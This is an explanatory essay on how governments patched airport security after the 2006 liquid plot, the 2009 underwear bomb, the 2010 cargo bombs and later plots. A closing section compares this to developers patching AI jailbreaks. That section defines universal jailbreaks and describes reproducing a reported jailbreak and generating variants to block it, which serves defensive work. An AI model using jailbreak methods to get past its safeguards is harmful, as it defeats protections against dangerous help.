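A CT scanner X-rays a bag from many angles, and a computer calculates how strongly each small block of the interior absorbs the X-rays. Absorption depends mainly on how dense the material is and which chemical elements it contains. Software can isolate the liquid in a bottle, compare its measurements with those of known explosives and alert an officer if they are too similar.

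With this equipment, an airport can inspect each large bottle instead of banning them all. British airports that have made the change usually allow containers of up to two litres. Passengers can leave their liquids in their bags, and an officer has to deal with a forgotten bottle of water only if the software raises an alarm.

If the software flags anything that slightly resembles an explosive, officers will spend their time searching harmless bags, but if it flags only very close matches, it may miss something dangerous. Small differences in the false alarm rate matter at a large airport. Heathrow handles about 7,000 passengers an hour, according to Calder. If each had one bag, a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would mean 70 unnecessary searches an hour, and 5 per cent would mean 350.

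A scanner that admits two-litre bottles has to recognise an explosive to stop it, whereas under a size limit the formula makes little difference as long as a small amount is not a serious threat. Hawley wrote in 2008 that terrorists kept changing their formulas and that he did not expect them to stop. If they find a new one, somebody will have to update the scanners' software, so the patch cycle may continue even where passengers no longer notice it.

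### Why the repeal took so long

Officials described the limit as temporary from the beginning, and they repeatedly gave dates for ending it.

| When | Who | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2008 | Hawley, TSA | A technical solution in early 2009 | The limit stayed |
| October 2008 | Hawley, TSA | No size limit from autumn 2009 and no restrictions by the end of 2010 | The limit stayed |
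| 2019 | Boris Johnson, UK prime minister | Easier rules at major British airports by 2022 | The government moved the deadline |
| Later | Rishi Sunak's government | New scanners in use by 1 June 2024 | Some airports missed the date |

Hawley's plan depended on a newer kind of X-ray machine that scanned bags from several angles, since CT scanners were still too large and expensive for most checkpoints. He expected better software would soon let the machines recognise dangerous liquids, first in a separate tray and then inside a packed bag. In August 2010 Pistole was still writing that the software was nearly ready.

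After he left office, Hawley changed his mind about waiting. In a 2012 essay, he proposed allowing all liquids (Mother Jones, 2012). He argued that the TSA's job was to prevent a catastrophic attack on the transport system. Schneier, who had argued with him five years earlier, quoted the essay with approval in *Hawley Channels His Inner Schneier*.

The European Union moved in smaller steps. From January 2014, its airports had to screen medicines, special foods and duty-free liquids in sealed bags with equipment designed to detect liquid explosives. This made the exemptions safer but left the 100 ml limit in place for other liquids.

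In Britain, London City and Teesside airports installed CT scanners early, and by June 2024 they had let passengers carry larger containers for more than a year. On 9 June, eight days after the national deadline, the Department for Transport ordered airports with the new machines to return to the 100 ml limit. It called this a temporary step to allow improvements to the equipment. Calder's sources told him that the scanners had mistaken sunscreen for a serious threat and had raised alarms over bananas and over books packed next to laptops. The industry was more worried that a machine might pass something dangerous as safe.

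The EU restored the limit at all its airports on 1 September 2024, also because of concerns about some of the new scanners. Airports that had spent heavily on the scanners had to enforce the old rule again, although passengers at the British ones could still leave their small bottles in their bags.

These reversals were embarrassing, but they are evidence that the authorities were not simply giving in to tired passengers. They had relaxed the rule because they believed scanners could replace it, and they restored it when they came to doubt the scanners. The testing beforehand was weak, since the problems emerged only after the scanners had been in use for months at busy airports.

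The second attempt to lift the limit has been more cautious. In July 2025 the European Commission approved one model of scanner, made by Smiths Detection, for screening containers larger than 100 ml, and let airports that had the machine decide whether to use it for this. In Britain, each airport has to satisfy government inspectors before it can lift the limit. Birmingham and Edinburgh were among the first to lift it, in the summer of 2025, and Gatwick followed.

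Heathrow finished the change in all its terminals on 23 January 2026, after a security upgrade that cost £1 billion. The airport expects to save 16 million plastic bags over an unspecified period, according to The Points Guy. Other British airports were still waiting, including Manchester, which had installed new scanners throughout but did not yet have permission to accept larger bottles.

The plotters had meant to attack flights from Heathrow. Airlines operated 41,000 flights from there to the United States in 2025, and passengers can now take a large bottle of water through security before boarding one. Flying back, they have to empty it before security at the US airport. The risk is much the same in both directions, but the airports have different equipment, and the two governments disagree about when the equipment is good enough.

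The United States has kept the 3-1-1 limit. David Pekoske, then head of the TSA, told The Points Guy in late 2024 that the end of the limit was "not around the corner". In July 2025, days after the agency stopped requiring most passengers to remove their shoes, the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, said she was also questioning the liquids rule (Sachs, *TSA isn’t ready to allow water bottles nationwide, experts say*).

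In September 2026, officials were considering a much smaller change that would let members of PreCheck, a programme for travellers who have passed a background check, carry full water bottles through some checkpoints, according to CBS News' *Some TSA PreCheck travelers may be able to bring full water bottles* (2026). The limit on other liquids would remain. Travel Noire's *PreCheck Travelers, You Might Not Have To Dump That Full Water Bottle* reported that the change could come within months or take up to a year. Pistole, by then long out of office, doubted that it would happen before the year-end holidays. The TSA had not announced a decision by early October.

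A shortage of machines is one obstacle. Ynet reported that the TSA had 1,162 CT scanners at 296 airports and no money to install them everywhere. That would cover fewer than six in ten of even the roughly 2,000 checkpoint lanes the agency was operating in 2008. Hawley had planned to wait until the technology was in enough places for one rule to apply across the country. Britain instead lets each airport change when it is ready, which has brought the benefits sooner but means passengers have to check the rule at every airport they use.

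## Body scanners after the 2009 underwear bomb attempt

On 25 December 2009, a passenger on a Northwest Airlines flight to Detroit tried to set off a bomb hidden in his underwear. The liquid limits and metal detectors could not stop a solid explosive hidden under clothes. The TSA responded to the attack by doubling its planned order of body scanners and making them its main check on passengers wherever it could. By then, governments had known about bombs worn on the body for at least five years.

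### The Russian bombings and the pat-down

Explosions on two Russian airliners on 24 August 2004 killed about 90 people. Investigators found that two women had worn the explosives on their torsos, according to The Washington Times (2004).

The 9/11 Commission had warned of this weakness only a month earlier. It wanted the TSA and Congress to "give priority attention" to detecting explosives on passengers (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Detection of Explosives on Airline Passengers*). As a start, it said, officers should check everyone selected for extra screening. American airports already used machines to screen checked luggage for explosives. But most passengers only walked through a metal detector, as an Associated Press story in the Sun Journal (2004) pointed out five days after the bombings.

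Apart from test equipment at six airports, the TSA had no equipment that could detect a non-metallic explosive on a passenger, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Airport Patdown Procedures Modified*. So on 22 September its officers began using the more invasive pat-down and searching more people. Mark Hatfield, a TSA spokesman, called the pat-down "an old-fashioned, low-tech tool" that the agency would have to use until it had a technological solution. He said officers searched 2.1 million passengers in an average week and received 12 complaints.

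That is one complaint for every 175,000 searches, but most people who dislike a search never file a complaint. Many who did were women who objected to officers touching their breasts. In December the TSA told its 45,000 screeners to keep to the "chest perimeter", as CBS News' *New Rule For Airport Patdowns* reported. Screeners could search a woman's breasts only if a hand-held metal detector went off there or the outline of her clothing looked irregular, according to the Saipan Tribune's *Local TSA adopts revised pat-down procedures* (2004).

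The TSA said the new method still reduced the risk. But a metal detector is a poor trigger for a search meant to find explosives that contain no metal, so in practice the softer rule depended on an officer noticing something odd about a passenger's clothes.

### The puffers

In the same month, Congress passed a law directing the TSA to improve its detection of explosives at checkpoints. The agency responded first with the explosives trace portal, better known as the puffer. This booth blew air at passengers to dislodge particles from their bodies and clothing, then analysed the particles for traces of explosives.

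The TSA bought 207 puffers and sent 101 to 36 airports, beginning in July 2005. GAO later found that tests in 2004 and 2005 had already suggested the machines were unreliable. The TSA had written 157 requirements for them but tested only some, and officials could not say which. The manufacturers had also set up the field-test machines differently from the laboratory ones, and they needed more than six months to recreate the version that had passed. During those months, the TSA decided to give General Electric a contract without competition.

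Dirt and humidity at airports then caused breakdowns. General Electric's puffers were supposed to run for at least 1,460 hours between serious failures, or about two months of continuous use. In the first five months of 2006 they averaged 559 hours. They also used up filters faster than expected, which made them expensive to maintain. The TSA stopped sending them out in June 2006 and worked with the manufacturers for more than a year to fix them, but failed. By 31 December 2009 only nine were left in airports.

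Officials told GAO that they had hurried to deploy the puffers because of the Russian bombings, but nobody ever demonstrated that the machines made checkpoints more secure. Five years after the 9/11 Commission's advice, an American passenger who did not set off an alarm or get picked for extra screening could still board without any check for explosives on his body.

### Flight 253

Another warning came in August 2009. A member of al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, the network's branch in Yemen, got a meeting with Prince Muhammad bin Nayef, who ran Saudi Arabia's counter-terrorism effort, by pretending he wanted to surrender. He set off a bomb hidden on or inside his body, which killed him but only slightly injured the prince.

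The same group was behind the attempt on Northwest Flight 253 four months later. Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, boarded in Amsterdam after passing through a standard security check. As the plane approached Detroit, he tried to set off his bomb, but it caught fire instead of exploding, and passengers and crew overpowered him. He pleaded guilty in 2011 and received a life sentence.

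American officials had a chance to stop him before he reached an airport. His father had gone to the US embassy in Abuja, worried that his son had come under the influence of extremists and was planning to travel to Yemen. The embassy's information went by cable to the National Counterterrorism Center, which collects reports on suspected terrorists and nominates names for the government's watchlist. According to *Homeland Security* (Larence and Lord, 2010), a statement to Congress by two GAO directors, the centre said that the cable did not meet the standard for adding someone to the list, which is a reasonable suspicion of links to terrorism, and did not show that the warning came from the man's own father.

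The centre was supposed to consider information from every available source, and other agencies had more information. A White House review concluded that the government had enough information to uncover the plot and possibly disrupt it, but that analysts had failed to connect it.

Putting Abdulmutallab on the watchlist might have stopped him in several ways. The State Department could have revoked his visa. American border officers posted at some foreign airports could have asked the airline not to let him board. If officials had also put him on the No Fly list, which is much smaller and has a stricter standard, the airline would have had to refuse him. If they had put him on the Selectee list, for people who may fly after extra screening, screeners could have patted him down.

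Adding more names would have led to more mistaken matches, though. GAO had reported in 2006 that the authorities had mistaken tens of thousands of people for someone on the list because their names were similar, and that some of them had missed their flights. Still, a watchlist can be used against attackers whatever their method, and the government already had the information in its files. Using it better would probably have been a surer way to stop this attacker than any machine.

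### From 40 scanners to 1,800 and back

The TSA first field-tested body scanners in October 2007, at Phoenix airport, more than two years before the attack, according to *Changes in Airport Passenger Screening Technologies and Procedures* (Elias, 2011). By the end of 2009 the agency had 40 scanners at 19 airports. According to Defense Daily, six airports used them in place of metal detectors at some checkpoints, and the other 13 used them for random checks and for passengers who had set off an alarm. The TSA already planned to have 878 scanners by 2014.

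After the attack, the TSA raised that figure to 1,800 and decided to use the scanners as the first check on passengers wherever possible. ABC News' *TSA Salutes a 'Very Good Year' Despite 2009 Security Failures* reported critics' complaints that the agency too often focused on past threats. This criticism only partly fits the scanners, because the agency had chosen them before the attempt to bomb Flight 253.

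| Date | Scanners at airports | Planned total |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | 40 | 878 |
| January 2011 | 486 | 1,800 |
| March 2014 | about 740 | 878 |

Staff cost far more than the machines. A scanner cost about $170,000, so the extra 922 came to about $157 million before training and installation. Each scanner needed three full-time employees, and GAO put the staffing cost at $369,764 per scanner per year. GAO assumed that each scanner would last seven years, so the additional staff could cost up to $2.4 billion, about 15 times as much as the machines.

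The TSA had not compared costs with benefits for either the original plan or the larger one. Officials said the Department of Homeland Security's rules did not require this comparison, and that they had equivalent information from an estimate of lifetime costs and a study of the alternatives. That study dated from 2008, before the agency doubled the order. GAO continued to press for a full analysis, because the same money might have reduced risk more if spent elsewhere.

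The TSA cut the larger plan to 1,250 scanners in 2012 and to 878 in 2013, the same number it had wanted before the attack. GAO's *Advanced Imaging Technology* (2014) attributed the cuts to changes in screening, including PreCheck. Auditors had found that some scanners stood unused for much of the time. Even after the cuts, GAO expected the TSA to spend more than $3.5 billion on existing and future scanners over their lifetimes.

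### Would a scanner have found the bomb?

In March 2010 GAO told Congress that it "remains unclear" whether a scanner would have detected Abdulmutallab's device, and it repeated this in a letter that June and in testimony that December. In October 2009, before the attack, it had criticised the TSA for not assessing whether terrorists could evade the scanners by changing their tactics. The TSA was about to spend heavily on the machines without that assessment, which matters most against attackers who adapt.

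TSA officials answered that the scanners had completed testing under airport conditions at the end of 2009 and had done as well as a pat-down. A scan took about 20 seconds, compared with two minutes for a pat-down. The Patriot Post's *GAO* (2010) reports that its columnist asked whether the agency disputed the auditors' finding. A spokesperson, Sterling Payne, replied that there was "no silver bullet technology" but that the scanners were "very effective" at detecting threats, including explosives, and were one part of a layered strategy.

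She did not say in her reply whether a scanner would have found this bomb. The test results are classified, so outsiders can't check whether the TSA's confidence or GAO's doubts are justified. GAO was working from preliminary information and never said a scanner would have missed the device. Defense Daily wrote that a scanner would probably have found it.

In October 2010 the TSA made its pat-down much more thorough, partly in response to bombing attempts and intelligence about how terrorists hid explosives. If the old pat-down was inadequate, a scanner that only matched it might have been inadequate too.

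The TSA's 1,800 scanners were meant for American airports, so none of them would have screened Abdulmutallab, who boarded in Amsterdam. For attacks on flights into the United States, foreign governments' decisions about scanners mattered more than the TSA's order. The Netherlands and Nigeria, where Abdulmutallab had changed planes on his way to Amsterdam, both decided to use scanners after the attack. By the end of 2010, at least 13 countries besides the United States were testing or installing them, or had promised to.

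### How the two kinds of scanner worked

The TSA bought two kinds of body scanner. Both send energy through a passenger's clothes and build an image from what reflects off the body and anything on it.

A millimetre-wave scanner sends out radio waves from two antennas that rotate around the passenger. A computer turns the reflections into a three-dimensional image, which GAO compared to a fuzzy photo negative.

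Backscatter scanners used a much weaker X-ray beam than hospital machines do, and they measured the X-rays that bounced back from the body instead of those that passed through it. They produced one image of the front of the body and one of the back, and the images looked like chalk etchings.

Neither kind of scanner could tell an explosive from a wallet, so passengers had to empty their pockets completely. At first, they also still had to take off their shoes.

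The X-rays worried some passengers, although the dose was very small. Mahadevappa Mahesh, the chief physicist at Johns Hopkins University Hospital, estimated in PBS's *After Christmas Bomb Plot, New Airport Screening Techniques Examined* that one chest X-ray equals 1,000 to 2,000 backscatter scans. He thought the scanners were safe but wanted pregnant women and children to be able to refuse. The European Union was more cautious and excluded X-ray models when it approved body scanners in 2011.

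### Privacy and the new pat-down

The images caused more controversy than the radiation. They clearly showed passengers' genitals and any piercings, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Critics called the scan a "virtual strip search", and the American Civil Liberties Union wanted Congress to ban the use of scanners as a first check on passengers.

The TSA tried to keep the person viewing an image from knowing whose it was. One officer viewed the image in a closed room, out of sight of the passenger, and a second officer stayed with the passenger but could not see the image. The viewing officer could not bring a phone or camera into the room. The millimetre-wave machines blurred faces, and the system deleted each image after the officer cleared it. These precautions required staff and floor space, and passengers had to trust that the TSA was following them.

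Passengers who refused the scanner got a pat-down. From October 2010, officers used the front of the hand instead of the back and felt higher up the thigh and around the groin. Complaints followed, as they had in 2004, but this time the TSA did not give way. Its head, John Pistole, admitted to Congress that the search was more invasive and said he had no intention of changing it. He had a stronger case than his predecessors because a man had just carried a bomb in his underwear onto an airliner. Polls also showed that between 75 and 80 per cent of Americans supported the scanners.

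### The court ruling and the rule of 2016

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued the government. In July 2011 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the TSA should have asked for public comments before making scanners a main check at airports. The agency had argued that the change was a matter of its own procedures, but the court found that it affected too many travellers, and intruded on them too much, to be an internal matter.

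The judges rejected the group's larger argument, that the scans were unreasonable searches under the US Constitution. They gave weight to the need to detect explosives and to the passenger's right to choose a pat-down. They also let the TSA keep using the scanners while it consulted the public, because an immediate halt would have disrupted airport security.

The TSA did not publish a proposal until March 2013. The final rule, the Federal Register's *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016), appeared on 3 March and responded to comments on radiation, privacy, costs and whether the scanners worked. By then the scanners had been in routine use for about six years, so passengers had little chance of changing the agency's decision, though it had to defend that decision in public.

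### What automatic detection changed

By 2016 the most serious privacy problem had already been solved. In July 2011 the TSA began installing software that replaced the image of a passenger's body with a generic outline, so officers no longer had to see the image. The outline appeared on a screen at the checkpoint, and an officer there searched the passenger in the places marked on it.

Congress made the privacy software compulsory in 2012, with a deadline that the TSA later extended to June 2013. Rapiscan, which made the backscatter scanners, could not deliver a working version in time, so the TSA ended Rapiscan's contract in January 2013 and removed the machines. The stated reason was privacy, not radiation or a failure to detect bombs. The millimetre-wave scanners received the software and remained in use.

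The software gave more false alarms than human viewers had. In laboratory tests, the rate was higher for overweight passengers than for those of normal weight, and higher for people wearing turbans or wigs. These groups were therefore more likely to get a pat-down after the scan, so they gained less privacy. The TSA could not say how often this happened at real checkpoints because, although its scanners recorded alarms, headquarters did not collect or analyse the figures.

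The TSA also knew little about how well the officers and the machines worked together. A scanner stops a bomb only if it raises an alarm and the officer then finds the object. If each step worked nine times out of ten, for example, about one bomb in five would get through. The TSA judged the scanners by laboratory tests that did not include the officers. It required airports to run drills with dummy bombs, but about half of the airports with scanners reported no scanner drills between March 2011 and February 2013. The officials GAO asked were not sure which office was supposed to enforce the requirement.

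The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (2015) told Congress that its covert tests, which included the screening officers, had found "significant vulnerabilities" in 2011 in screening with the scanners then in use, and again in a more recent round. In 2014, American university researchers tested a type of backscatter scanner that the TSA had withdrawn and found that it worked well against naive attackers but not against adaptive ones who understood the machine.

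The TSA had planned to upgrade its scanners to a higher detection standard by the end of 2012. In March 2014 they still met only the basic standard of the machines installed in 2009, although new software had removed the naked images.

### The 2012 plot

Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula kept targeting airliners. It tried bombs in air cargo in October 2010, and by the spring of 2012 it had returned to underwear bombs, with an improved version meant for a flight to the United States. News of the plot broke on 7 May. Investigators were examining whether the bomb's "sophisticated new design" could have passed through airport security, according to TheBlaze's *Internal DHS Report* (2012).

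The group was clearly adapting, but what it was adapting to is less clear. Its first underwear bomb got past a checkpoint and then failed to explode, so its bomb-makers had reason to improve the design even if nobody had bought another scanner. They may also have hoped the new version would get past the scanners, or planned to use an airport that had none. The return to underwear does suggest that the scanners had not led the group to abandon the method.

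The plot failed because the man the group chose to carry the bomb was an informant working with Saudi intelligence and the CIA, not because of checkpoint screening. He took the device out of Yemen and handed it over, and it ended up in an FBI laboratory.

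## Printer cartridges, laptops and powders, 2010 to 2018

Between 2010 and 2018, governments made new rules on printer cartridges, electronic devices and powders. All three travel in bags or as cargo, which body scanners do not inspect. If attackers were changing their methods to avoid the scanners, the change should be visible in these years. The cargo bombs of October 2010 fit that pattern fairly well. In the later attacks, the bombers either relied on help from airport staff or showed no sign of reacting to a particular rule.

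### Bombs sent as air cargo

On 27 October 2010 a woman left two parcels addressed to Jewish organisations in Chicago at the FedEx and UPS offices in Sana'a, Yemen. Each contained a printer with a bomb in its toner cartridge. Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula had sent them, ten months after its underwear bomb failed over Detroit. One of the parcels travelled on two Qatar Airways passenger flights before it reached Dubai.

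Police found the bombs because of a tip from Muhammad bin Nayef, the Saudi prince whom the group had tried to kill in 2009. He phoned the White House on 28 October, and the Saudis supplied the parcels' tracking numbers. But the first search at East Midlands Airport in England found no explosives, and police lifted their cordon. American officials insisted on another search, and a laboratory found the bomb that afternoon. Theresa May, the British home secretary, told MPs that the bomb could have brought down the aircraft, according to the government's *Home Secretary updates Parliament on airline bomb plot* (2010).

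*Case 36* (Mueller and McClure, 2014) traced the tip to Jabir al-Faifi, a former Guantanamo detainee who had joined the group and then surrendered to the Saudis. The Long War Journal (2010) reported that American officials doubted that account, and Yemeni officials suspected a Saudi double agent. Both versions attribute the tip to someone with access to the group.

The weakness in cargo screening was well known. A 2007 law required the United States to screen all cargo on passenger aircraft, and by August 2010 airlines were doing so on flights leaving American airports. Senator Lieberman, who chaired a hearing on the plot, said in *Opening Statement for Chairman Joseph Lieberman* (2010) that only about 60 per cent of cargo on passenger flights arriving from abroad was screened. He described the system for cargo-only aircraft as "a kind of patchwork". American intelligence also had a more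 specific warning in September, when it intercepted three parcels on their way from Yemen to Chicago. They contained no explosives, and officials later took them for a trial run.

Britain responded first. From midnight on 1 November, it banned toner cartridges of more than 500 grams from hand baggage on flights leaving British airports, and allowed only regular shippers with approved security to send them as cargo. May said the measures would last a month at first, while officials and the industry worked out a long-term system. A week later the United States banned cartridges of 16 ounces (about 450 grams) or more from cabin and checked bags on domestic flights and flights into the country. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bare feet to pat-downs* noted that the ban did not cover the small cartridges in most home inkjet printers.

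No passenger was known to have carried a cartridge bomb, so the limits on baggage were a guess about the next attack. The guess was reasonable, because on 5 November the group announced that it wanted to use the idea against passenger aircraft too. But a rule about one piece of office equipment is a very narrow patch. The group's English-language magazine, *Inspire*, mocked the British limit, asking, "Do they think we have nothing to send but printers?" (quoted in Non-Intervention's *Osama lectures Obama, Brennan and Petraeus on how the mujahideen will beat*, 2010). This is rare direct evidence that attackers read the rules governments make against them.

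The plot also led to a broader change in how customs officers choose which parcels to search. At the time, airlines flying to the United States from most of the world had to send a list of their cargo four hours before landing, so on long flights the plane was already in the air when an analyst first saw the list. Bersin and Pistole (2010), the heads of US customs and the TSA, told the Senate they wanted the data before departure so that officers could hold a suspicious parcel on the ground. Trials began within weeks, but sending the data before departure became compulsory only in June 2018.

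Advance data is a more general measure than a limit on cartridges because it can help against a bomb in any kind of parcel, but it still depends on knowing what to look for. Customs had screened more than 57 million cargo records in the previous year, and after the plot it rewrote its computer rules to pick out similar shipments.

### The $4,200 claim

In November 2010, *Inspire* published a special issue about the plot with "$4,200", the amount the group claimed to have spent, in large type on the cover. The group called the plot Operation Hemorrhage and said it had taken three months to plan and carry out, according to the Taipei Times (2010). Porges, in *Guest Post*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, listed the group's three stated goals: to get the parcels past the latest security equipment, to frighten the West into spending billions on new procedures, and to do as much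 damage as possible to the American economy.

The group had reasons to exaggerate. It published these goals after both bombs had failed, and Mueller thought it was trying to make the failure look better. One of its leaders wrote that destroying the planes would have been only "a plus", though the group had built bombs that could do so. In the same issue, it claimed responsibility for a UPS plane crash in Dubai that September, which investigators did not attribute to terrorism. The $4,200 figure is also hard to check, and is unlikely to include the cost of training a bomb-maker or maintaining a base in Yemen.

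The strategy could make sense even if the group invented it afterwards. If every cheap, failed attack leads to an expensive rule, attackers can gain something without destroying a plane. A billion dollars of new security would be about 240,000 times what this plot supposedly cost. The magazine said the West now had "two choices", either to spend billions inspecting every package in the world or to do nothing and wait for another attempt.

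Governments instead stopped freight from Yemen and Somalia, kept high-risk cargo off passenger planes, and used shipping data to decide which parcels needed a closer search. These measures cost money, but they did not require opening every package. The law already required screening all cargo on passenger flights, so the group cannot take credit for that expense.

The Detroit attack is better evidence for the group's argument, because the TSA's plan for extra body scanners, which it later dropped, could have cost more than $2 billion. Checking every passenger is expensive even when there are few attackers, because there are so many passengers. The attackers' strategy therefore works better when governments respond by checking everyone than when they can search selectively.

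### Devices that had to switch on

In July 2014 the TSA announced that officers at some foreign airports with direct flights to the United States might ask passengers to switch on their phones and other devices. Passengers could not take a device on board if it would not turn on.

This rule did not follow an attack. News reports described intelligence that al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula was working with militants in Syria on bombs that airport equipment would struggle to detect. Bombs inside electronic devices were not new. The one that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 was in a radio-cassette player.

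The check needed no new machines, so airports could start it quickly. It was only a rough test of whether a phone was really a phone, and passengers with flat batteries had to give up their devices or miss their flights. No publicly known plot failed because of the check.

### Two bombings with inside help

On 31 October 2015, in the deadliest attack of the period, a bomb destroyed Metrojet Flight 9268 over Egypt's Sinai peninsula and killed all 224 people on board. The plane was flying from the resort of Sharm el-Sheikh to St Petersburg. The Islamic State's Sinai branch claimed responsibility. Investigators suspected that an airport worker had helped get the bomb on board, though no public trial has established how it got there. Britain stopped its airlines from flying to Sharm el-Sheikh for almost four years.

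On 2 February 2016, a bomb went off on Daallo Airlines Flight 159 about 20 minutes after it left Mogadishu for Djibouti. The explosion killed the bomber, but the crew turned back and landed with the other 80 people alive. Somali investigators concluded that the bomb was in a laptop. Security footage showed airport workers handing the bomber what appeared to be the laptop after he had gone through the checkpoint. Al-Shabaab, the Somali branch of al-Qaeda, claimed the attack, and a military court later convicted a former airport security official and several others.

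In March 2016 another laptop bomb exploded at the airport checkpoint in Beledweyne, Somalia. It injured several people but never reached a plane.

The Daallo bomber's helpers gave him the device beyond the point where officers inspect bags, so a stricter rule for passengers would not have stopped him. To prevent that kind of attack, an airport has to vet its staff and search them as well as the passengers. The Department of Homeland Security still cited the Metrojet and Daallo bombings the following year to justify a ban on passengers' laptops.

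### The laptop bans of 2017

On 21 March 2017 the United States banned large electronic devices from the cabin on direct flights from ten airports in the Middle East, North Africa and Turkey. Passengers had to put laptops, tablets and cameras in their checked bags. Britain announced a similar ban the same day. Officials cited intelligence that terrorists were trying to smuggle bombs onto planes in such devices, but they kept the evidence secret. News reports differed on whether it concerned al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula or the Islamic State.

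Egypt, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey were on both governments' lists, which otherwise differed.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Flights covered | Direct flights from ten named airports in eight countries | Direct flights from six countries |
| Countries on this list only | Kuwait, Morocco, Qatar, United Arab Emirates | Lebanon, Tunisia |
| Airlines affected | Nine, none of them American | 14, six of them British |
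| Devices banned from the cabin | Anything larger than a smartphone | Anything larger than about 16 by 9.3 by 1.5 cm |

The absence of Lebanon and Tunisia from the American list means little, because neither country had direct flights to the United States. It is harder to explain why Britain did not restrict flights from the Gulf airports of Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Doha, which had many flights to Britain. Britain and the United States share a lot of intelligence, so they probably weighed similar information differently.

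Critics suspected that the American ban was meant to protect American airlines from Emirates, Etihad and Qatar Airways. No American airline flew directly from the ten airports, so the ban affected only foreign competitors. But the British ban affected British airlines too, which makes it unlikely that the threat was a pretext.

Moving laptops to the hold could improve security because many airports checked hold bags with better machines than they used at the checkpoint, and a bomber could not reach a device in the hold during the flight. But a battery fire is harder to put out in the hold than in the cabin. The ban was also easy to avoid, since a passenger from Dubai could change planes in Europe and keep a laptop in the cabin.

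The American ban lasted about four months. On 28 June 2017 the homeland security secretary, John Kelly, announced tougher standards for the roughly 280 foreign airports with direct flights to the United States, including closer checks of electronic devices and more use of explosives-detection dogs. Airlines that failed to comply risked a ban of their own. Abu Dhabi met the first requirements within days and came off the list on 2 July. Riyadh was the last to come off, later that month. Britain lifted its ban more slowly, one airport at a time.

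Airports could get out of the laptop ban much sooner than the liquid limits because they could begin with extra searches and trace swabs instead of waiting for a new kind of scanner. The affected airlines also had a strong reason to hurry. Emirates had already cut flights to five American cities that spring, partly blaming the new restrictions. Kelly's standards then extended the closer checks to far more airports than the ban had covered.

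### The Sydney plot and the powder checks

On 15 July 2017 two brothers in Sydney, Khaled and Mahmoud Khayat, tried to get a bomb hidden in a kitchen appliance onto an Etihad flight to Abu Dhabi. Another brother, who was fighting for the Islamic State in Syria, had put Khaled in touch with a senior member of the group. According to AVERT's *Which Australian terrorist plots have been directly connected to Islamic State*, the group's operatives in Turkey mailed the explosive and other parts to Australia.

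The bag was reportedly too heavy when they reached the check-in desk. The Week's *Sydney terror plot 'organised by IS chief overseas'* reports that, according to police, the attempt ended before the bomb got to security. An airline's weight limit may therefore have done more than any checkpoint rule to stop it. The Australian authorities learned of the plot later that month from a foreign intelligence service, and police made arrests on 29 July. A court sentenced the two brothers to 40 and 36 years in prison.

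The TSA began checking powders more closely at American airports that summer, according to Creedy (2018) in *Powders face increased scrutiny on flights to the US*. It extended the checks to flights from abroad on 30 June 2018. Passengers carrying more than 350 millilitres of powder in their cabin bags, about as much as a soft drink can holds, might face extra screening. The TSA said they could not take a powder into the cabin if officers could not establish that it was safe. Fortune's *Flying Soon?* (2018) gave talcum powder, dry spices and protein mix as examples.

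This rule was milder than the 100-millilitre limit on liquids, because officers could let a large tub of protein powder through if they were satisfied that it was harmless.

The Sydney plot was only part of the reason for the powder checks. A TSA official told CNN that the plot "contributed to the current focus on powders", according to AFAR's *TSA Implements New Carry-On Rules for Powders*. The official added that powder explosives had always been a concern, and that the agency had spent nearly a year on the foreign rule, assessing the threat and testing its response. Good Morning America reported that the TSA was also worried about pepper spray and the opioid fentanyl. The powder checks were therefore less of a rushed reaction to one plot than the 2006 liquid ban was.

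### Which moves were responses to a rule?

The attacks and plots from 2010 to 2018 are too few to analyze statistically, so the only option is to examine what the attackers were trying to avoid in each case.

The cargo plot is the best candidate for a case of attackers adapting to new screening. Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula moved from a bomb in a passenger's underwear to bombs in parcels within ten months, while airports were installing body scanners. American officials suspected the same bomb-maker, Ibrahim al-Asiri, in both plots, and the group listed beating the latest security equipment as a goal. But it also had other reasons to use parcels. They did not require a volunteer willing to die, and sending a volunteer had become harder after Britain stopped direct flights from Yemen following the Detroit attack. The group also said it wanted to hurt the air freight industry. By 2012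 the group had gone back to underwear bombs, so the scanners had at most diverted it for a while.

This kind of displacement may still help the defenders. Mueller wrote that hiding the bombs in cartridges made them hard to detect "but also difficult to detonate". By his count in 2014, only one of al-Asiri's bombs had ever exploded, the one his brother carried to the meeting with bin Nayef. But British experts found that the East Midlands bomb could have gone off, so a more complicated design does not guarantee failure.

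The device rules of 2014 and 2017 are harder to judge because the intelligence behind them remains secret. If it was accurate, bomb-makers were trying to get past the machines that inspect bags. They might have chosen bags because bombs had become harder to hide on passengers' bodies, but terrorists had been hiding bombs in luggage for decades before the first body scanner.

The Daallo bomber's helpers gave him the laptop after he had passed the checkpoint, presumably because they feared that officers would find the bomb. This was a response to ordinary bag screening, which long predates body scanners. The Metrojet bombing may have involved the same tactic. In both cases the attackers seem to have chosen airports where they could find someone to help them.

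No public evidence suggests that the Sydney plotters were responding to a particular checkpoint rule. *Operation Silves* (2020), a study based on evidence from their trials, noted that the Islamic State had rarely targeted aviation in Western countries. After the bomb failed to get past the check-in desk, the brothers gave up on bombing the plane and tried to make a device to release poisonous gas.

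## Patching AI jailbreaks one at a time

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Some jailbreaks work for only one question, while a universal jailbreak works on most or all requests a safeguard should block. This makes a universal jailbreak more useful to someone who needs help with every step of a long task.

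Developers patch jailbreaks much as governments patched checkpoints, by studying a method that worked and blocking it. But jailbreaks are far easier to measure than plots against airliners, because a developer can pay people to attack its system and count the results of hundreds of thousands of attempts.

### From a report to a patch

A developer starts work on a patch when it learns of a jailbreak from paid testers, outside researchers or its own monitoring of conversations. Its staff first reproduce the jailbreak to confirm that it works. Blocking only the exact text would achieve little because an attacker can reword it in seconds, so the staff have a language model write many variants that apply the same method to other prohibited requests.

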